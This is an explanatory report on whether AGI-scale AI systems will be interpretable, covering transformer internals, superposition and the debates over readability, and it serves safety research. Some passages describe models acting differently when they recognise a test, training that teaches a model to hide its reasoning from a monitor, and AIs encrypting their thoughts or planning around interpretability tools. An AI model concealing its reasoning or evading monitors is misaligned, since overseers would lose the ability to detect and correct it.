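# Whether AGI-scale AI systems will be interpretable by default, and what would count as a revolutionary advance in interpretability

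## What the question asks, and how a language model is built

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation in the network's computations, by identifying which internal parts produce a given behaviour and how. It is an open question whether present methods, improved at the usual pace, will be enough to explain systems at the scale of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or whether those systems will require a kind of technique, or a way of building AI, that does not exist yet.

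The difficulty starts with how neural networks are made. Programmers write the instructions that an ordinary program follows. For a neural network, engineers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Nobody chooses those numbers or the algorithm they implement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape that results. Access to a model's files is not enough to understand it, because someone can read every number in them and still not know what the numbers do.

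### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model should continue with "Austin".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (here about eight). The model holds a table with one list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the list for each of the eight. These lists, typically thousands of numbers long, are the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each position in the text carries through the model. Then come the layers, often dozens of them. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both read the stream, compute something and add the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

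$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added to it. Because layers only add to the stream, the final stream equals the initial lists plus the sum of everything each part added. Barez and colleagues call this view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual parts.

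Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At the position of "is", a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, from each position up to that point. It turns the match scores into shares that sum to one, then adds to the stream a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by their shares. This is how information about "capital" and "Dallas" can reach the last position, where the model produces the next word.

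The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds to the stream that activation times a fixed vector:

$$\Delta h = a_i(h)\,w_i, \qquad a_i(h) = \sigma(r_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

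The input weights $r_i$, the offset $b_i$ and the output vector $w_i$ are the same for every text, and only the activation $a_i$ changes. The neuron adds nothing when its activation is 0, and three times its output vector when its activation is 3. The function $\sigma$ can be a simple ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many recent models instead get the activation by multiplying two readings of the stream. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) writes this structure as "gate × up". The activation can then be clearly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its vector. In both designs, the MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus at most a constant. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector",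 since the text determines only how much of its fixed vector the neuron adds or subtracts.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts these scores into probabilities. According to Amodei, researchers found that when the model processes the Dallas question, an internal representation of Dallas activates one of Texas, which together with "capital" activates one of Austin. Researchers call a set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour a circuit.

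The fixed numbers described so far (the lookup table, the matrices behind queries and keys, every $r_i$ and $w_i$) are the model's weights, and "parameters" means nearly the same thing. Training sets the weights, while activations are computed anew for each input. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Austin", a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The training procedure shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss does not reward weights for being understandable to people.

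### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The neuron formula suggests interpreting a model one neuron at a time, by noting what activates each neuron and what it adds. For example, a neuron stands for blue if its activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else, and if changing it by hand moves the output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

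A neuron can seem to have several unrelated functions when described by its inputs, but only one when described by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One neuron is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". Much of the earlier work described neurons only by what activates them.

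The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, each as a direction in its activations. They find "feature" hard to define, and their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network that tolerates small overlaps can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions.

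An example with two dimensions and three concepts shows both the benefit and the drawback. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The concepts could be "the text is in French", stored along $(1, 0)$, "it mentions a dog", along $(-0.5, 0.87)$, and "it contains code", along $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The network stores a text as the sum of the directions for the concepts that apply to it. To read a concept back, the network multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the products. A ReLU then sets the result to zero if it is negative.

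| Concepts present | Stored pair | Readings for French, dog, code | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the readings for the other two are −0.5 instead of 0. This error is the interference, and here the ReLU removes it completely. When two concepts are present, both are read at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so the stored pair of numbers is the same as for an empty text, and no method of reading could distinguish the two cases.

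Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts appear together. If each of the three appears independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more appear together in about three texts out of ten thousand, so the scheme goes wrong in roughly 1 per cent of the texts that contain at least one of them. Giving two concepts a dimension each and dropping the third would lose the third in every text that contains it. The example also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two stored numbers are the outputs of two neurons, the first responds to all three concepts (positively to French, negatively to dogs and code) and the second responds to both dogs and code.

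Training can find such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five artificial features, of differing importance, in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, in a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

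None of this establishes that large language models work the same way, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, as Shi and colleagues show with a simple counterexample. If two concepts are stored in two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts. But the concepts' directions are still perpendicular, so they don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original. In the residual stream no single coordinate is special, so there is little reason to expect each coordinate to carry one meaning. In the MLP the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual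 stream but not in the neurons, and Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples altogether.

If networks do not pack unrelated concepts together, researchers can study the neurons directly. If they do, researchers must first separate the concepts, usually by training a second network to approximate what the original would look like unpacked, and errors in that approximation become errors in the explanation.

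### What "interpretable" can mean

People who disagree about whether AI will be interpretable are often asking for different things. The most modest request is for an answer to a specific question about a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model might have improved, or it might have recognised that it was being tested. Researchers could investigate this without an account of the rest of the model. They edited its activations, subtracting a direction associated with being under evaluation, and misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 per cent.

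Reliably detecting a whole class of problems is harder, because a check that finds nothing has to be good evidence that there is no such problem. The person running the check does not know in advance what to look for, and has to know how often the check misses problems. Amodei means this kind of detection when he writes of a "brain scan" for deception, power-seeking and other flaws, and when he gives Anthropic's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

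The most demanding sense is an explanation of the whole model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals". Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would take something close to a full explanation. The phrase "other practical goals" covers nearly everything else, which suits a field with many aims but makes the definition a poor guide to whether the field has succeeded.

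Progress in one of these senses need not bring progress in another. Amodei concedes that even someone who knew every concept and circuit in a model would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to make a diagnosis. Nanda and colleagues report useful safety results from "highly-incomplete" understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach to them. Public forecasts differ partly because they concern different senses. Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Part of the disagreement is real, though, because both forecasts are about reliability.

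In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out the "circuits" programme, which treated image models as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. A car detector, for instance, responded to wheels below the body of a car. Anthropic applied the approach to language models from 2021 and found that most of their neurons responded to a mix of unrelated things. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of features from large models with sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, but this did not lead to full explanations. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems where partial understanding already helps. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar turn at Anthropic,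 towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata and others at the company Goodfire have meanwhile gone the other way, and think the prospects for explaining networks from their own neurons are better than the field had feared.

### "By default" and "AGI-scale"

In this report, an AGI-scale system is an AI system of the largest size trained, with ability at or above that of human experts in most fields. It is interpretable by default if people can interpret it with present methods and steady improvements to them, without a new kind of technique or a deliberate change in how they build AI. Running today's methods on more computers, or having AI agents do the labelling, still counts as default, but training a network under special constraints so that people can read it does not. Engineers sometimes change an architecture only to make it learn better, and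 the result happens to be easier to read. This borderline case also counts as default, since the change would have happened anyway.

Researchers can already measure how size alone affects a network's interpretability, which is part of the question. Open models with trillions of parameters exist, and anyone with enough hardware can record their activations and switch parts of them off. Cammarata reports studying neurons in models up to that size, including Kimi K3.

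The effect of a system's ability on its interpretability is harder to test in advance. Elhage and colleagues point out that if AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not at first understand the feature that represents it. Parameter counts don't measure that difficulty. Testing it requires systems that have discovered things people didn't know, and a way to check explanations of concepts that nobody had before.

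## Arguments that very large systems will be unreadable

There are five separate arguments that people will be unable to read very large AI systems, and some rule out more than others. Even if people cannot fully explain a model, they may still be able to detect that it is lying, which could be enough for a safety check.

### Inscrutable matrices and alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the best-known argument in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of a trained network, and that graphs of its attention are no help to someone who needs to know whether it was planning to kill people. He adds that the contents would make little sense to people even if they could see them. In steps:

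1. Training selects a network's numbers only by how well the network performs.
2. Nothing in this process makes the network work with human concepts.
3. People can follow an explanation only if it uses concepts they have or can learn.
4. So people with complete access to a powerful system's numbers may still be unable to say what it is planning.

One of Yudkowsky's examples fits the third step well, though he uses it to explain how a superintelligence could win by means nobody foresaw. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. A patient teacher could teach them that physics, but the argument depends on concepts that people cannot learn, or cannot learn in time.

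The second step looks doubtful for language models, which learn from human writing. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that training a model to predict people does not make it think like them. They compare the model to an actress who predicts what a drunk person will say next, who does not get drunk and would predict worse if she did.

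So far, the evidence from today's models mostly counts against these arguments. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* describes expecting language models to have emotions with no human counterpart, or to lack some human emotions, and noticing almost no sign of either. Conversation is weak evidence here, because a model could seem human whatever is happening inside it. Findings from inside the network should count for more, and the circuit that goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin consists of concepts anyone would recognise. But researchers can only label the concepts they recognise, so a concept that no human has would probably end up among the parts they can't explain.

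Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, also uses the word "alien", but for a different claim. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that the intelligence produced by scaling deep learning is not directly comparable to human intelligence. He adds, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary of the same name, that it is getting harder to understand exactly how capable these systems are. This difficulty in measuring ability would exist even if every concept inside the model were familiar.

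By 2025 Yudkowsky was putting more weight on the pace of research. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page for the book, he and Soares compare today's models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant. He and Soares say interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure. They guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. They doubt it will catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is typically much more complex than the last.

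These fractions are guesses that span a factor of a hundred. But the claim about pace is directly relevant to whether systems will be interpretable by default, and it does not depend on the systems having alien concepts. It is also compatible with success by other means. Yudkowsky and Soares once advised a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to, and they would still give that advice.

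Researchers at the independent lab Transluce recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a second model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it chose 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were at positions previously associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. Once the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but he points out that the same mistake in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix. He is right that reading a network takes much more work. But the demonstration counts against the idea that a network's concepts are alien, because the model had confused decimals with dates, a mistake anyone can understand.

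If the argument is right, very large systems may be hard to explain fully, and it may also be hard to detect whether one was planning to kill people. But a detector needs to recognise only a few concepts, such as deceiving someone or being under test, and a model could represent those in a recognisable way even if it had thousands of others that no person shares. Yudkowsky also argues that, even with perfect detection, knowing that a medium-strength system plans to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system that doesn't.

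### More detail than anyone can hold

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A commenter replied that this is probably impossible if full understanding means that a person can answer any question about the model without handing the question to another system. The commenter argued that a capable model takes in much of the world's detail, which is more than any person can hold in mind.

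The commenter thinks that even having a person answer one question at a time, looking up only the details that matter for it, fails if the answer has to be certain. The person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns the answer, which again requires the whole model. In the Dallas example, researchers can show that a representation of Texas led to "Austin" in one sentence. To show that the model always finds capitals this way, they would have to rule out a memorised list of cities and capitals in some other layer, along with every alternative nobody has thought of.

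The defender can weaken the claim again and ask only for good evidence. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks two things seen in real models make it hard in practice. These are self-repair, where later parts of a network make up for a part that researchers have switched off, and negative heads, which are attention heads that lower the score of the answer the rest of the model favours. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for "Austin", and a later negative head subtracts a third of whatever support for "Austin" it receives. Together they add 2. If a researcher switches off the first head, the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 2 even though the first head was adding 3. When many parts compensate like this at once, an important component can look unimportant.

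The best reply is to drop the two conditions that make the task impossible, which are that an explanation must rule out every hidden alternative and that people must work without help from other systems. Engineers and doctors act on explanations that don't meet the first condition, and people still credit them with some understanding. As for the second, Nanda, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), mentions the possibility that large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could inspect every learned feature in detail, although he says he cannot reason well about such a situation. People would then have to trust the systems that did the inspecting. The commenter likes most of the research that Gao recommends and objects mainly to how he describes the goal.

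The argument is about explaining a model fully, but it also weakens the evidence from searches that find no deception. Researchers can show that a model lied by finding the computation that produced the lie, whatever else the model contains. If they find nothing, they may have missed hidden structure. Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), makes the same distinction. He is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

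### No shortcut to prediction

Peter Park's argument, from *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), starts from the idea of computational irreducibility. Some processes have a shortcut to their future. If a number doubles at every step, its value after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = 2^t x_0$$

and nobody needs the values in between. Now take a different rule: halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. There is no known formula of this kind for it, so to find out where 27 will be after fifty steps, people take the fifty steps. A process is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can reach its later states without going through the earlier ones. Park argues as follows:

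1. An AGI-scale agent acting in a complex environment is plausibly irreducible, as ecosystems and brains are.
2. The most efficient way to predict an irreducible agent is to run it in that exact environment. Data about its internals offers no shortcut.
3. A safety plan based on interpretability needs predictions from the internals, and needs them soon.
4. So detailed interpretability is unlikely to provide a reliable safety plan.

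For the first step, Park relies on ecologists, who explain why ecosystems are so hard to predict. Nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter, the parts interact in complicated ways, and the system can create new situations. Park thinks this applies to AI agents too. He cites the Human Brain Project, which by his account spent 1.6 billion dollars trying to build an accurate predictive model of the brain and failed. He accepts that coarse models, which ignore most of the detail, can work. For example, the gas laws predict pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. But in biology and economics, he says, the predictions that remain accurate in new conditions are usually modest ones, such as whether a quantity will go up or down.

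Several commenters accepted that nobody can predict everything an advanced AI will do, but said interpretability doesn't require that. One of them, Erik, pointed out that people who roughly know how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though they cannot name its next move without running it. Similarly, he suggested, researchers might find a computation that checks whether a model is still in its training environment, change the result, and watch the model start trying to scam simulated people. Erik called this story unrealistically optimistic, but argued that irreducibility does not rule it out.

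He also used Park's recommendation to argue against him. If the best way to learn what an agent will do is to run it, then the best way to learn whether it will betray people is to give it the chance. Researchers want to read the agent's internals because that experiment is dangerous.

Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument would apply equally to human beings, who are at least as complicated as the systems Park describes but predict one another quite well from goals and habits. Park agreed, and said he had mainly meant that it is hard to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain. That may well be true, but irreducibility does not establish it. A different reader complained that Park had treated a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Coarse models work badly in ecology and well in chemistry, and nobody can say in advance whether neural networks will be more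 like ecology or chemistry.

The Human Brain Project is also weak support. A commenter, beren, who has worked in neuroscience, thought it might just have been badly managed. Beren also suggested that a model's planning and values might be separate from its knowledge of things like chairs, so people could ignore that knowledge. This would also weaken the argument from detail. But beren thought this separation was most likely in a system with hand-designed parts, and Park doubted that a system simple enough to be predictable in this way would reach AGI.

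Park's argument is therefore an objection to full prediction, and most of it does not apply to detecting deception. One part does apply because, as another participant pointed out, an AI could cause a disaster through its effects on the outside world without containing anything that looks like an intention to do harm. A deception detector would correctly find nothing in such a system.

### Methods that fit only today's designs

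Interpretability methods rely on particular facts about current models, such as that every layer adds to a residual stream and that concepts correspond to directions in it. Future systems may be built differently, and what researchers have learned may then stop applying just when it matters most. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Henry, who builds interpretability tools, says that his tools rely on concepts being directions, and that a superintelligent model for which this is false would need different tools.

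How well existing interpretability methods carry over to a new model depends on its design. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, so an explanation of a behaviour has to include the router's choices, but the neurons still work in the usual way. A text diffusion model drafts many positions at once and revises them over several rounds, so there may be no single step that determines the next word. A method that traces a prediction back from the last position would need a new starting point.

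A looped transformer, also known as a model with recurrent depth, reuses the same layers. If $F$ stands for a block of $k$ layers, the model computes

$$h^{(r)} = F\big(h^{(r-1)}\big), \qquad r = 1, \dots, L$$

and only then produces a token. With 12 layers and 4 rounds it carries out 48 layer steps using the weights of 12. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), cites a Google paper from 2025 which found that such a model comes close to an ordinary model with $k \times L$ layers on many reasoning tasks. The difficulty for interpretability is that the same neuron now runs in every round, on a different stream each time. A label that fits it in the first round may be wrong in the fourth.

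Loops also affect a much simpler way of reading a model, which is to check its chain of thought for signs of bad intent. Reasoning models write this text before they answer, and people or other models can read it. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layer steps per token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A looped model can do more steps per token, so it needs to write down less. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, warned that it may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

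A dispute over this began in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that improved the model, reportedly recurrent depth, would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that some experts saw this as a dangerous step towards opaque reasoning, while Pachocki said OpenAI was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 warning.

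Pachocki's more specific answer, as 新智元 reports it, was that the computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, Astra can do roughly twice as much work between one written token and the next, which is far from doing all its reasoning without writing any of it down. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also questions whether loops have anything to do with hidden reasoning.

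Even if developers limited the loops, ordinary progress would still make models better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve this ability, as does lower perplexity in the base model, the model before further training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.8 would have a perplexity of 1.25. Pretraining aims to lower it. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they scale. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that better base models do more reasoning without writing it out.

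All this makes the loss of readable text likely, even if the architecture doesn't change, but it does not show that activations will become unreadable. A looped model still passes lists of numbers from one round to the next, and its developer can record all of them. OpenAI names activations as another way to monitor a model.

Unlike Park's argument, the argument from a change of design applies to partial detection at least as much as to full explanation. If researchers fit a detector to one model without knowing why it works, it may fail on the next model, and they may not notice. Gao therefore argues for aiming for deep understanding, which he thinks is more likely to survive the change or to show warning signs before it fails. Whether the change would also rule out interpretability by default depends on how large it is. Adapting a known method to a looped model would be steady improvement,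 but a design in which concepts were no longer represented as directions could require a new kind of technique.

### Pressure to look clean

*AGI Ruin* also makes the last argument, which doesn't depend on alien concepts or new designs. Suppose developers have a detector for bad thoughts and train a model until the detector stops reacting. Training rewards the model equally for having fewer bad thoughts and for having them in a form the detector misses. Yudkowsky concludes that optimising against an interpreted thought "optimizes against interpretability". Developers will be more tempted to train on the detector's readings the better it seems to work, but doing so makes those readings less informative.

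Developers can produce a weaker version of the effect without training against the detector, by using it only to discard models. If 10 of 100 candidate models have a hidden flaw, and a detector catches 9 of them with no false alarms, discarding the flagged models leaves 91, one of them flawed. The share of flawed models falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but running the same detector again will not find the one that remains. Training against the detector is worse, because it changes the models and can create hidden flaws that none of the original 100 had.

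A commenter on Gao's essay thinks that selecting on a signal brings on concealment more slowly than training against it. They hope that deep understanding will hold up better under pressure than a simple detector, because it would let developers find out what went wrong and correct the cause. Another commenter warns that in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to oversee. Park worried that even without selection, a system that had read about interpretability tools could plan around them. He wanted researchers to keep their interpretability plans off the internet and out of training data, but by his account, many AI safety researchers opposed keeping the plans offline.

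Of the five arguments, this one poses the most serious problem for detecting flaws. A complete explanation of a system would reveal any flaw, but if the argument from detail is right, nobody will have one. Someone who accepts both arguments has to rely on partial detectors and be careful about how often they act on what the detectors find.

The most direct reply is that developers can choose not to apply this pressure. They can reserve a detector for a final check and never train on it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer who fixes a model after every failed check and then tests it again is still selecting for models that pass.

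In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was reassuring because a model that cannot deliberately shape its reasoning cannot easily disguise it. But OpenAI's November study weakened that reassurance by finding that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control.

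Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning $C$ is informative about its output $Y$. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is what remains afterwards. If yes and no are equally likely, reasoning that always gives the answer away carries one bit, and empty phrases carry none. No detector takes part in the training, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide it from a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case.

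That is good evidence that concealment can be reversed when it appears as a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer. But a model that had a hidden plan and gave an ordinary answer with matching reasoning would also score well on this measure.

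## Arguments that large systems will turn out readable

One of the best-known optimistic arguments appears in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), written when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger, a colleague, warned that the essay was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed. By this account, Olah saw interpretability as compilation in reverse. A compiler turns source code that people can read into machine code that they can't, and a good enough interpretability method would turn a network back into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, and getting it might mean inspecting every neuron, but it would be faithful to the network.

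Whether this stays possible depends on how readability changes as models get stronger. Olah drew this relationship as a curve.

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression that predicts house prices has a coefficient for floor area, which is the price of an extra square metre. Readability then falls. Olah's explanation was that weak networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes instead. An image model that can't represent "dog" might use some mixture of brown fur, grass and pointed shapes that only roughly matches dogs.

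With more capacity, the concepts become cleaner and readability rises again. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to read than AlexNet, from 2012. His team also found that many image networks recognise a dog by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the two, a method that is easy to follow. Olah expected readability to keep improving until about human-level performance. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, so readability would fall a second time.

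So the curve still includes the alien concepts that Yudkowsky warns about, but they appear later. Hubinger concluded that interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. He suspected that the final fall in the curve only reflects the limits of an unaided human reader. People with AI assistants might be able to interpret more capable systems. Systems at or above the level of human experts would be at the peak or just past it, where a small error in the curve matters most.

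### Does the valley exist?

The dip in the middle became known as the valley of confused abstractions. The forum discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* quotes an exchange with Neel Nanda, who thought the curve was wrong for language. Nanda said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". The other person replied that one-layer transformers might still be on the first downward slope, with today's large models somewhere in the valley. That is possible, but it makes the curve very hard to test, because almost any result will fit unless someone can say in advance where a model belongs on the horizontal axis.

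Olah then joined in and asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, based on some informal observations of image models. A network with no hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

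Confused concepts are one possible explanation for this pattern, and Olah listed several others. The digit networks may have overfitted, learning peculiarities of their training examples, while AlexNet and InceptionV1 had a harder dataset that left less room for this. In that case, readability depends on the data as well as the model. The later models may also have had less superposition, since a network with more neurons may need to overlap fewer concepts. Overfitting and superposition could interact, because a feature that responds to one peculiar training example is very rare, and overlapping rare features does the least harm. The pattern might also be specific to vision, or to the models Olah studied.

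He suspected a mixture, but thought superposition was the main cause of difficulty in language models, because their features are typically much rarer than those of image models. This removes most of the reason to expect interpretability to recover there. More capacity should fix confused concepts, but a larger language model also learns more rare concepts, so its neurons may still not outnumber them.

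Another participant explained Nanda's contrast between text and images by saying that text reaches a model as separate tokens, which suits clean, logical algorithms, while an image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. The same person had found that a tiny network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) was very clean.

Another suggestion was to change what the vertical axis measures. Suppose people can explain 9 of a tiny model's 10 abilities, and 500 of a large model's 10,000. The share they understand has fallen from 90 per cent to 5, while the amount has grown more than fiftyfold. The rise on Olah's graph could therefore hold for the amount but not the share. The share matters more to someone looking for a hidden flaw, which could be anywhere in the unexplained 95 per cent.

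More careful measurements of image models don't show the rise either. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. They showed people images that strongly activated a feature, then asked them to click where it would respond in a new image, or to describe it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for the larger of two models trained conventionally on labelled images. They scored between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models, although these models classified images more accurately.

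Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on any of three visual tasks. With six models, only a very strong correlation could have been significant, so this is poor evidence that the two are unrelated, though better evidence against a strong upward trend. They suggest that the newer models may have "superhuman" features, which would match the far end of Olah's curve. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that features that respond to large, diffuse regions of an image are harder for people to identify. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was one of the more readable of the four. They also cite a 2023 study in which Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image models and concluded that more capable ones are not necessarily easier to interpret.

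### Are the matrices to blame?

In the essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices: (Maybe) the Best of All Possible Worlds* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn disputes the suggestion in the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" that a different kind of AI would be easier to read.

The first question is whether general intelligence requires a connectionist system, meaning one made of a massive number of simple, uniform units joined together, like a brain or a neural network. 1a3orn asks readers to imagine a universe where it does. Animals there would become smarter by growing more units, and programmers would spend decades writing specialised systems by hand before simple networks overtook them within a few years. 1a3orn says that universe would look exactly like ours, but grants that this is no proof.

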